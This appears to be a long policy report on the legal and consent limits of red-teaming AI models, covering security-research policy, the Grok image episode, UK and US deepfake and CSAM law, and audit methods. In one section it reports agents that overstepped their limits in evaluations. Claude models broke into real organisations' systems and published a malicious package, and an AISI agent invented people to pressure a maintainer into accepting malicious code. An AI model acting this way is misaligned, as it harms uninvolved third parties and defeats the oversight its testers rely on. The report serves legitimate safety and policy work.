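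The policy is also about *security* flaws, and Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Finding a way to read other customers' chats is clearly security research, but checking whether a chatbot gives women worse financial advice, or whether an image generator will undress people, might not be, even though the public has at least as much interest in the answer.

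Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also bans people from getting round the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. AI researchers asked for one in 2024 and were refused, but the reason was mostly good news for them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that common techniques don't break section 1201 on their own. These include using jailbreak prompts, getting round limits on the number of requests, and opening a new account after a ban.

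The Center is an interested party because it hosts the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had asked for this clarification, but it acknowledges that the researchers didn't get an exemption. Security researchers can rely on an existing one, but someone who breaks encryption to study bias in a model probably remains exposed to liability. The ruling also doesn't affect contracts, so opening a new account after a ban may be fine under section 1201 but still breaches Anthropic's policy.

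Most testers are more likely to lose their account than to be sued. Longpre and colleagues cite past cases against conventional security researchers, and OpenAI's argument in court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit, but no lawsuit against someone for safety-testing a model. Still, a freelancer or student who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably give up testing because a lawsuit is possible.

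A company can waive its own right to sue a tester, but it can't exempt the tester from criminal law. This limit matters most for tests that might produce illegal images.

In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, an advocacy project for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten regulates researchers or makes them liable for anything, but none gives them a safe harbor either.

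Disclose.io is concerned about an indirect effect on people who use AI models to test other systems. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with a signed contract to do it. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference. The bills set very high thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and developers were already refusing these requests.

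Disclose.io considers Connecticut's wording the best of the ten because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. An authorised test therefore isn't a cyberattack under that law. But the definition only excludes the test from the risks a developer must plan for, and doesn't stop the developer from treating the test as misuse.

### When an authorised test reaches someone else's system

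Permission to test a model doesn't cover everything the model can reach. In 2026, several organisations ran into this problem while testing AI agents, models that can take actions such as running code or using websites. They had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the agents could hack. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

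Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during testing. The company found the incidents by reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs. The models were supposed to break into fictional networks and find a hidden piece of data, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using.

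In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

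By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed on September 9. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate.

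The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

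AISI had all the permission it needed from the models' developers, but none from the project's maintainer or from GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. In Anthropic's tests, too, the organisations that were harmed had not agreed to the test, although the developer had.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI had clearly told its agents where to stop. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to finish without going out of bounds.

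AISI has since started requiring a positive reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks an agent's attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sealed environment by default, check it before every evaluation, and state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt.

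Anthropic recommends that instructions for an agent phrase a boundary as an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies if the agent turns out to have access, but a false claim may lead it to treat whatever it has found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real system, so an order may not be enough, and the network controls have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

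### What a written authorisation should contain

A tester who has permission should get it in writing before the test begins. OpenRouter's application form and Anthropic's rules for outside testers already cover much of what the written permission should include. The example below is for an imaginary retailer that has hired someone to test its new chatbot.

| Element | What to write down | Example |
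|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact system and version, who controls each part, and what is out of bounds | The test copy of the chatbot, but not the live website or the payment system |
| Accounts | Every account and access key that the tester will use | Two accounts created for the test, which the retailer has reported to its model provider |
| Dates | When testing may start and when permission ends | March 1 to March 12, during office hours |
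| Limits | Permitted kinds of test, volume, banned content and network access | Up to 5,000 text prompts; no real people's names; no internet access for the chatbot |
| Stop contact | Who can halt the test, how to reach them, and when the tester must call | The retailer's head of security or her deputy, by phone |

The person who signs the authorization must have authority over the target. A retailer whose chatbot runs on another company's model can authorize testing of its own application, but not of the model supplier's systems. The tester should therefore attach the supplier's approval or the part of its terms that allows the test. An employee who manages the chatbot may not have the authority to sign for the retailer.

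Listing the accounts helps the provider recognise the traffic and lets the retailer show afterwards which requests came from the test. The end date matters because products change. If the retailer connects the chatbot to customers' order histories in April, permission given in March shouldn't cover testing that connection.

The limits have to apply to the tool as well as the tester. If the contract excludes the live website but the tool's settings don't, an automated scan can break the agreement in seconds. For an AI agent, the operator should put the same limits in its instructions and enforce them on the network.

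A tester who finds real personal data, or a system that might belong to somebody else, should pause the test and call the stop contact without waiting for a complaint. AISI's team shut down its runs within an hour of an alert from its own security monitoring, whereas Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April and nobody noticed them until July.

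## What consent is needed before a test uses a real person's face, voice or name?

An operator needs consent from any person whose likeness (their recognisable face, body, voice or name) the test will use, and the consent has to cover the kind of output the attack might produce. A company that hires a security firm to attack its image generator can authorise the attack. But if the firm uploads a photo of a local newsreader, the newsreader is a third party who has not consented.

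Developers' terms only partly cover consent to use a person's likeness. OpenAI bans using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which mainly protects viewers from deception. An obviously fake picture that humiliates someone confuses nobody, and neither does a realistic one that stays in a test log. OpenAI separately bans non-consensual intimate content and harassment, whether or not the content could confuse anyone. A red-teaming policy that copied only the likeness clause would miss much of what an attack on an image generator can produce.

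### Does an image that nobody sees harm anyone?

A tester might argue that an output does no harm if nobody looks at it and the operator deletes it. The person never finds out, and the picture reveals nothing true about their body because the model made it up. Most evidence of harm comes from people who know about the images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation and ruptured social lives. By this argument, an image deleted before anyone sees it can't cause those harms.

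But it is possible to wrong people without making their lives worse. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. The stranger has done you no harm, but has used something you had a right to refuse. Someone who makes a sexual picture of a colleague and then deletes it has used the colleague's likeness in much the same way. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which US participants strongly opposed creating such images as well as sharing them. A survey can't establish whether an unseen image is harmful, but given these results, an operator can't assume people wouldn't mind.

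In red teaming, other people also usually see the image, and it is rarely fully deleted. PyRIT stores its results by default, human reviewers check the scores, and a hosted model's provider may keep its own copy. For *Generating Attribution Reports for Manipulated Facial Images* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 30 annotators studied altered faces next to the originals for at least a minute per pair. On X, some sexualised images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

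An image made in a laboratory doesn't always harm the person it shows, if harm means making their life worse, but it still wrongs them. An operator who promises that nobody will ever see the image usually can't guarantee that. Operators can answer many of the same questions with invented faces, so there is seldom a good reason to take the risk.

### How outsiders documented the Grok episode

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, where users can prompt it in public threads. In late December 2025, Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and users began asking it to undress people in other users' photos. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images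 this month according to research* reports.

Several groups measured the problem by analysing pictures that users had already made:

- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini.
- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women.
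- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 65% of a 20,000-image sample as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as about three million out of 4.6 million.

The CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photos, or determined whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million images therefore probably include some that users requested of themselves or of invented people. That doesn't make the episode much less serious, but it means nobody knows how many of the images were non-consensual.

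This method creates no new images of anyone, which is a big advantage over an attack. The researchers still handle abusive pictures without the consent of the people in them, so their precautions matter. Bouchaud documented the worst outputs but did not publish them. He used a Google model to classify the images, whereas Fontana and colleagues ran an open model on their own machines and shared no data with third parties.

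In January, nine Reuters reporters tested whether Grok would edit photos of people after being told they had not consented. The reporters gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, asked for sexually provocative or humiliating edits, and made up stories in which the subject was an unwilling friend, colleague or stranger. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable. It also complied with 29 of 43 prompts in a second batch, though Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

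This design was clever because the refusal of consent was fictional and the people in the photos were part of the test. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. But it was a small spot check, and its subjects were nine journalists who presumably agreed to take part. The Independent gives no details of the terms, such as who would keep the pictures. The journalists' agreement also didn't amount to permission from the developers to attack their products.

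Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, 19 February to 27 March, when X's restrictions were in place. Of about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok made an image, roughly 3% contained a sexualised picture of a real person that a user had explicitly requested. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The 3% isn't comparable with the CCDH's 65%, because the CCDH counted every sexualised image, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rate changed.

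They had first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, but X refused. They then collected public posts through ten accounts made for the purpose. Their university's ethics board approved this, but it probably broke X's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked work on sexualised images by AlgorithmWatch, another research group.

### What valid consent has to cover

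If an employee volunteers her face to test whether her company's image generator will put real people in degrading scenes, "You can use my picture" is not enough consent.

Before a volunteer consents, the operator should describe the worst output the test could plausibly produce, because a model can go well beyond the request. Reuters reporters asked Grok to put a male colleague in a bikini and then in a more outrageous pose. One of the later images showed him with sex toys for ears, which few people who agree to a bikini picture would expect. If the volunteer agrees to swimwear but not nudity, the operator should leave out any attack likely to produce nudity, rather than promise to delete the results.

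The consent should also name the models and who runs them. Uploading her photo to another company's service gives that company a copy, while using a model on the operator's own server keeps the photo in-house. Her consent in March to a test of still pictures shouldn't cover a new model in June that can make her move and speak. Using her voice needs a separate agreement, since a convincing clone could be used to deceive her family or bank.

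Before agreeing to a test, the person whose face, voice or name it uses needs to know who will see the results, how long the operator will keep them, and whether they will appear in a paper, a talk or a dataset. Publication should require separate consent, because someone willing to help with a test may not want strangers to see the results.

Finally, volunteers must be able to withdraw consent. The operator can stop the test and delete its own copies, but it can't recall a dataset that others have downloaded, and it should tell volunteers this before they sign. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, people who register their appearance and voice as a "character" in the video generator Sora decide who can use it and can revoke access at any time. They can also see and delete any video that includes it, even another user's draft. A red team could similarly let volunteers see the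 outputs that include them.

OpenAI's rule for ordinary photos is weaker. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, users who upload a picture of someone else only have to attest that the person has consented. Because the user wants the video, a red team shouldn't accept this as proof and should ask the person in the picture. If that person is an employee, someone other than their manager should ask, and they should face no penalty for refusing.

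### Why a public photo or dataset doesn't include consent

Someone who poses for a holiday photo has agreed only to have that photo taken. If the photographer puts it online under a Creative Commons licence, others may copy it, but the licence doesn't grant the privacy or publicity rights of the person in it. A dataset maker can then lawfully collect the photo, and a tester can download the dataset, without anyone having asked that person about its use in attacks on AI models.

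Deepfake research shows how people's photos can be reused for purposes far from the original one. Lian and colleagues made 152,217 altered images from 100,000 photographs in two public collections. One was Flickr-Faces-HQ, which NVIDIA researchers gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the other was a set of celebrity pictures from the web. The alterations included swapping faces between randomly paired photos and changing features such as eyebrows and lips. This use is fairly mild and has the worthwhile aim of helping people spot forgeries. But an operator who used the same photos in a test of sexual content would have no better claim to consent and could do far more damage.

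Some dataset makers have asked for consent first. For the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook paid 3,426 actors who agreed to let it alter their likenesses, and used the footage to make more than 100,000 fake clips. Another dataset, DeeperForensics-1.0, used 100 hired actors who consented to having their faces manipulated. But it put those faces onto people in YouTube videos from an older dataset who had not agreed, and a consent check has to include everyone who appears in the output.

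| | Paid, consenting actors | Photos or videos scraped from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to alteration | Yes, within the terms of the agreement | Usually none |
| Contact with the person | Possible through the contract | Often impossible |
| Withdrawal | Possible until others hold copies | Only if people discover they are included and the maker offers removal |
| Range of material | Limited by budget and recruitment | Wide, including famous people and everyday settings |
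| Use in sexual or degrading tests | Only if the actors agreed to it | No |

Scraped data is more realistic than studio footage. In Facebook's challenge, the top detector on the public test set was about 83% accurate, but the overall winner, a different model, was only 65% accurate on a hidden set, half of which came from the internet. The two sets differed in other ways, so the actors weren't necessarily the cause, but a detector that works on studio volunteers may fail elsewhere. That is a reason to recruit more varied volunteers and film them in ordinary places, but it doesn't justify making degrading pictures of strangers. Even the paid actors had agreed only to face swaps for detection research, not to appearing in pornography.

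### What to use instead of a real person

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gives the clearest practical rule in its 2026 guide to red teaming consumer AI tools: testers should never generate a non-consensual nude of an identifiable person. The guide, whose author built a content red team at Google, tells them to use synthetic images or pictures of objects to see whether a tool has the capability. If a test has to take place on a public platform, they should make it visible only to themselves. If they can't and the content is legal, they should delete it immediately after posting.

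The table lists the main alternatives, with the safest first.

| Substitute | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invented face, voice or name | Whether a product makes sexual, degrading or deceptive content about an unknown person | Whether a filter recognises a famous face, or treats real people differently from fictional ones |
| Object in place of a person, such as a dressed mannequin | Whether a tool will attempt the edit at all | Filters that react to faces or skin, and how realistic the result would be |
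| Consenting tester | How a product handles a real photo, a voice recording or a private person's details | Famous people, groups missing from the volunteers, and anything they haven't agreed to |
| Public figure, for harmless content only | Whether a product recognises the name or face | How it responds to a harmful request about that person |

Tests should use invented people by default. An invented face has to look clearly adult, because sexual images of children can be illegal even if the child doesn't exist. The face can also resemble a real person's by chance, and a reverse image search should catch the more obvious cases. An invented name may belong to a real person, so the operator should search for it before asking a chatbot to make up crimes about someone with that name.

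The more serious problem is that a product that undresses an invented adult could be following its own rules, since some image generators allow nudity if the person is fictional. Testing whether it protects real people requires a real photograph. This is a good use for consenting testers, who can ask for clothed but plainly unwanted edits, as the Reuters reporters did. Volunteers can also ask a chatbot what it reveals about them, which can't be tested with an invented name.

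Testing on objects such as mannequins is safer than testing on volunteers, but the operator learns less from it. If a tool refuses to edit a picture of a mannequin, it may have a good safeguard or it may have detected no person in the picture. The result is more useful if the tool makes the edit, because this shows that it accepted the request.

An operator could test whether a product recognizes public figures by asking for a harmless picture, such as a senator opening a bridge, and checking whether the product blocks the name. But a product may allow that picture and still refuse a sexual one, so the harmless test can't measure how it handles a real person's name combined with sexual content. The developer can partly test this without creating a picture by switching off the image generator, sending a harmful prompt through the filter and recording the filter's decision. An outside tester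 usually can't do this and should leave the question to the developer.

Testing with invented adults instead of real people gives up less than it might seem. In the conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, celebrities made up 24% of the targets and private individuals 23%. The labels for public status were only 52% accurate, so these figures are rough, but a filter that recognised every film star would still have left many people unprotected. Most of the requests asked for changes to clothing, pose or body shape instead of outright nudity, and an operator can test for that pattern with invented adults.

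### What UK law forbids an operator to make

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* included an offence of creating intimate deepfakes, but the government took months to bring it into force. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, an update from the law firm Wiggin, reports that the Grok controversy prompted the government to act. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026.

In England and Wales, it is now a crime to intentionally create an image that looks like a photo or film of another adult in an intimate state, if that person doesn't consent and the creator doesn't reasonably believe they do. An intimate state can include wearing only underwear. Creating the image is an offence even if nobody shares or sees it, so deleting it afterwards doesn't undo the offence. The penalty is a fine, up to six months in prison, or both.

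*Requesting* such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. A manager who tells a contractor to generate a nude of a named politician could commit it even if the image generator refuses. It is less clear whether a private prompt counts, because the Act says a request must be directed or made available to a "person". A public post asking Grok for a picture is available to people generally, but a prompt to a model on the operator's own computer may not reach anyone. If the model produces the image, the operator may still have committed the creation offence.

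The Act treats consent to the image and consent to the request separately, so a volunteer's form should cover both. A court must consider any steps the accused took to check for consent when deciding whether their belief in it was reasonable. An operator with a signed form is in a much better position than one who relied on a photo being public.

The Act has no specific defence for red teaming. In the House of Lords, Baroness Owen proposed replacing the general defence of "reasonable excuse" with a narrower one for red-team software testing and reasonable political satire. The minister, Lord Ponsonby, replied that the general defence would apply only in "narrow and limited circumstances", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). The Act kept the general defence. A tester can argue that safety research is a reasonable excuse, but has to prove it in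 court and would find it hard to explain why the test needed a real person when invented faces were available. The government must publish a review of the defence by February 2028.

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required platforms and search services to have systems to take down a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. The duty extends to copies that the service identifies. It falls on the service, not the tester, but it could apply to a test output that the operator posts publicly or uploads to a site that hosts users' files. The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for use as an intimate-image generator. It lets courts order offenders to delete images, though this power was not in force by August 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, warned companies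 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### US law and the NO FAKES bill

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain non-consensual intimate images online, including realistic AI fakes of identifiable people. It doesn't criminalise making a fake of an adult and keeping it private. It also exempts some disclosures made reasonably and in good faith, including for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose. An operator might rely on that exemption to show an output to a colleague, but it would be a weak excuse for posting one on X. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours, much as in the UK.

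The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, not cloned voices or fake advertisements. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, which remains a bill, would give people a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Under the version introduced in 2025, a licence from a living adult to use such a replica would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. Red teams could adopt those terms now. Like the Take It Down Act, the 2025 version mainly covered replicas that reach the public, and it made exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and scholarship.

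### Data protection law on faces and voices

In the EU and the UK, a photo or recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and a fake that people can recognise as that person probably is too. An organisation therefore needs a legal basis for using it in a test. Consent is one, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An organisation can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, after weighing them against the person's own. The law also often allows scientific researchers to reuse data collected for another purpose if they take suitable precautions, so they may be able to use a photograph lawfully without asking the person in it. Purely personal activities are exempt, which may cover some hobbyists. A usage policy should set a higher standard for attack outputs, because the research rules were written with much less intrusive research in mind.

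The rules become stricter when software measures a face or voice to identify someone, because the measurements count as biometric data. An ordinary photo usually doesn't, but a test of whether a filter recognises a particular person might involve such measurements. In the US, Illinois requires private companies to get a written release before they collect scans of face geometry or voiceprints, and lets people sue companies that don't. An operator who uses a volunteer's voice to test a cloning tool should find out whether the tool makes a voiceprint and, if it does, include that in the consent form.

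## How can a model be tested for images that are illegal to make?

Prompting an image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the direct way to test whether it can produce any, but doing so can be a serious crime in the US and the UK. The operator has made CSAM if the model generates it, and may have attempted to make it even if the model refuses. The developer's permission is no defence, and using an invented child doesn't reliably avoid liability, because both countries ban many images of children who don't exist.

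Not testing is also risky, because a developer can only guess whether an untested safeguard against CSAM works. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet's growth rate implies that the charity found 13 the year before.

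### What US law forbids

US federal law bans CSAM mainly through a statute that covers pictures of real children, computer-generated images that look just like such pictures, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate obscenity statute covers other sexual pictures of minors, including drawings, if they are legally obscene. Both statutes punish attempts. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes trying to generate CSAM as unlawful in the US "regardless of intent or success". A tester who hoped the model would refuse might argue that she never meant to make an image, but she would be making that argument in defense against criminal charges.

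The statutes contain a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement. It might protect an operator who gets one by accident. But it doesn't cover producing the images, and an automated scan could exceed that limit within a minute.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, has made the best-known case for changing the law. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports her view that red teams work with "one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. No federal exemption protected companies or researchers who tested for CSAM. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own possession law, but a tester there could comply with state law and still commit a federal crime.

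Pfefferkorn would prefer that Congress pass a short, narrow law letting companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. If Congress doesn't act, the Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" like its 2022 policy on good-faith security research, or the president could issue an executive order, though a later administration could withdraw either one. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but she points out that this wouldn't scale.

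In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI nevertheless committed to principles from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies publicly describe how they test. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material but did not describe the method. Companies' silence is understandable if describing the tests might amount to admitting a crime, but it also means outsiders cannot judge whether the promises are meaningful.

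Thorn has the same problem. One of its engineers told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if the legal risks were clearer. When its detection software underperforms, Thorn has to wait for feedback from partners authorised to hold the material.

### The ruling on images kept at home

In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled in favour of a man who had allegedly generated such images at home, but the ruling concerned only the charge of possessing them. According to the government, Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make photorealistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

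Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Anderegg* on 25 August, Judge Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal. The Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material at home. In 1990 it allowed states to ban possession of CSAM at home when it shows actual children, but in 2002 it rejected the government's arguments for treating wholly virtual images the same way. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child. Lee expressed concern about the limits set by the earlier cases, but concluded that an appeals court can't change them.

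The ruling gives a red team almost no protection. The charge of producing the images still stands, and testing a model involves producing them. The ruling concerns possession at home, so it offers little protection to a company that keeps the images on a server or to anyone who sends one to a colleague. It also depends on the images showing no real child, which an operator can't easily guarantee because a model may have learned from photographs of real children and can reproduce a likeness. As a precedent, it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

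The US ruling may not last, either. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional rule behind the ruling has no real counterpart in the UK.

### The UK's testing defence

The UK has gone further than the US by creating a way for the government to authorise testers. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing for this material or exposed them to significant legal risk, and that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

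Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, under the heading "Obscenity etc offences: technology testing defence", has been in force since 29 June 2026. But it doesn't itself protect anyone. It gives ministers a power to create a defence, and several things have to happen before a tester can use it:

1. A Secretary of State (in practice, probably the Home Secretary) drafts regulations, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
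2. The Secretary of State authorises a particular tester. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations, and the tester can be a government department.
3. The tester keeps to any conditions, which the regulations can set directly or leave to the Secretary of State. The regulations may also charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.
4. If something goes wrong, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, where the regulations allow it. They may also make breaking a condition an offence, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

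The Act alone therefore gives an operator no defence. They also need regulations to be in force and an authorisation that names them.

The defence can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create illegal images, as the police might want to do with a seized model. It can also cover testing whether a technology *could* create them, which a developer needs to do before release.

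The Home Office had three kinds of material in mind: CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. This helps red teams that face the UK's new offence of creating an intimate deepfake, because the Act's list includes both that offence and the offence of requesting one. The list also includes some related crimes, such as publishing obscene material. It doesn't include the new offence of making or supplying an intimate-image generator, so someone who builds one for a test would need one of that offence's own defences. Ministers can amend the list through further regulations.

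The Act doesn't settle whether a tester who breaks a condition loses the defence as well as facing a fine. Without the defence, the tester could get up to ten years in prison for making an indecent image of a child, including a realistic fake. Whoever drafts the regulations should settle this, because few companies will volunteer employees for this work if a paperwork error could put those employees in prison.

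### The new offence of having an image-generator

Under the same Act, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create, or help create, child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty. The offence was not in force as of 25 August 2026.

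The Home Office describes the targets as offenders who optimise AI models for abuse, and promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act is worded more broadly, because a "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, and *facilitating* the creation of the images is enough. A general scanner such as Microsoft's PyRIT wouldn't be covered, because nobody made it for this purpose, but a set of prompts written to get such images out of a model might be. Whoever wrote the prompts could raise a defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but would have to prove it.

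The Act also extends an older offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover advice on creating these images, but that change wasn't in force by late August either. Once both changes are in force, a tool maker who ships prompts for this category will be taking a legal risk in the UK even if nobody runs them.

### Tests that never ask for the picture

Most operators will never have an authorisation to generate these images, so they need tests that produce nothing illegal. Several exist, but each measures something narrower than whether the model can produce illegal images.

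The simplest method is to test refusals in text. The operator sends a written request to a chatbot that has no image tool and records whether it refuses. US law defines CSAM as a *visual* depiction, so a written reply falls outside that definition, though not necessarily outside obscenity law. Canada's definition includes some written material, so an operator can't assume that a text test is legal everywhere. It would be sensible to cap the reply at a few words, which is usually enough to distinguish a refusal from compliance, and to store only whether the chatbot refused. However, a chatbot's refusal reveals little about an image generator, which may use a different model and different filters.

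A developer can disconnect the image generator and test the filter alone, as with requests about public figures, but this doesn't show how the generator would respond if a request got through.

Another approach is to test for each concept separately. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict a child and a nude adult should count as capable of combining them. An operator can check for each ability with lawful pictures, such as a clothed child at a birthday party and an invented nude adult, but must never combine the two. The test is crude, since any broadly trained image model with no restriction on adult nudity will fail it. It shows that the model has both abilities, but not how hard its safeguards make it to combine them.

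CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a study, led by Ana-Maria Cretu, which found that people can get round the obvious response to a failure, deleting pictures of children from the training data. The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the illegal image. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who worked on the project, told Mithani that the team could still get this picture after automatic filtering had removed about 94% of the images of children. Other red teams would do well to copy this design, because it tests whether a model can combine a supposedly missing concept with another while making only an innocent picture, though it can't prove that the illegal combination would behave in the same way.

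### The audit that stops before the image

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a test that examines a model's internals instead of having it generate an image. The announcement, published by WebWire as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, claimed "100 percent accuracy" in identifying models specialised for CSAM, but the paper by Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn supports a more modest claim.

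The method examines adaptors, small add-on files that specialise an image model for a particular style, person or subject. People usually make them with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Adaptors are cheap to train and easy to share, and offenders have used them to target particular children. CivitAI has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of adaptors in one month, so nobody could check them all by looking at the images they produce, even if that were legal.

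An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture. The researchers attach the adaptor, feed the model noise with no prompt, and record activity in its internal layers. They never convert the result into an image. They average the readings across the steps for each sample of noise, then average across all the samples. This gives each adaptor a numerical fingerprint. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors with known contents, then sorts the fingerprints into safe, adult and CSAM.

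The researchers first trained 1,000 adaptors on safe images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random to check whether the method was detecting the content or just quirks of the training. For two of the three base models it mostly detected content, but for the third it also responded to which dataset the images came from.

The CSAM test used 18 real adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for its successor SDXL and 74 for a newer model, FLUX.1-dev. These adaptors stayed with authorised organisations, so the researchers never possessed them. The researchers compared them with about 1,000 safe and adult adaptors from CivitAI. The method detected every CSAM adaptor for all three models.

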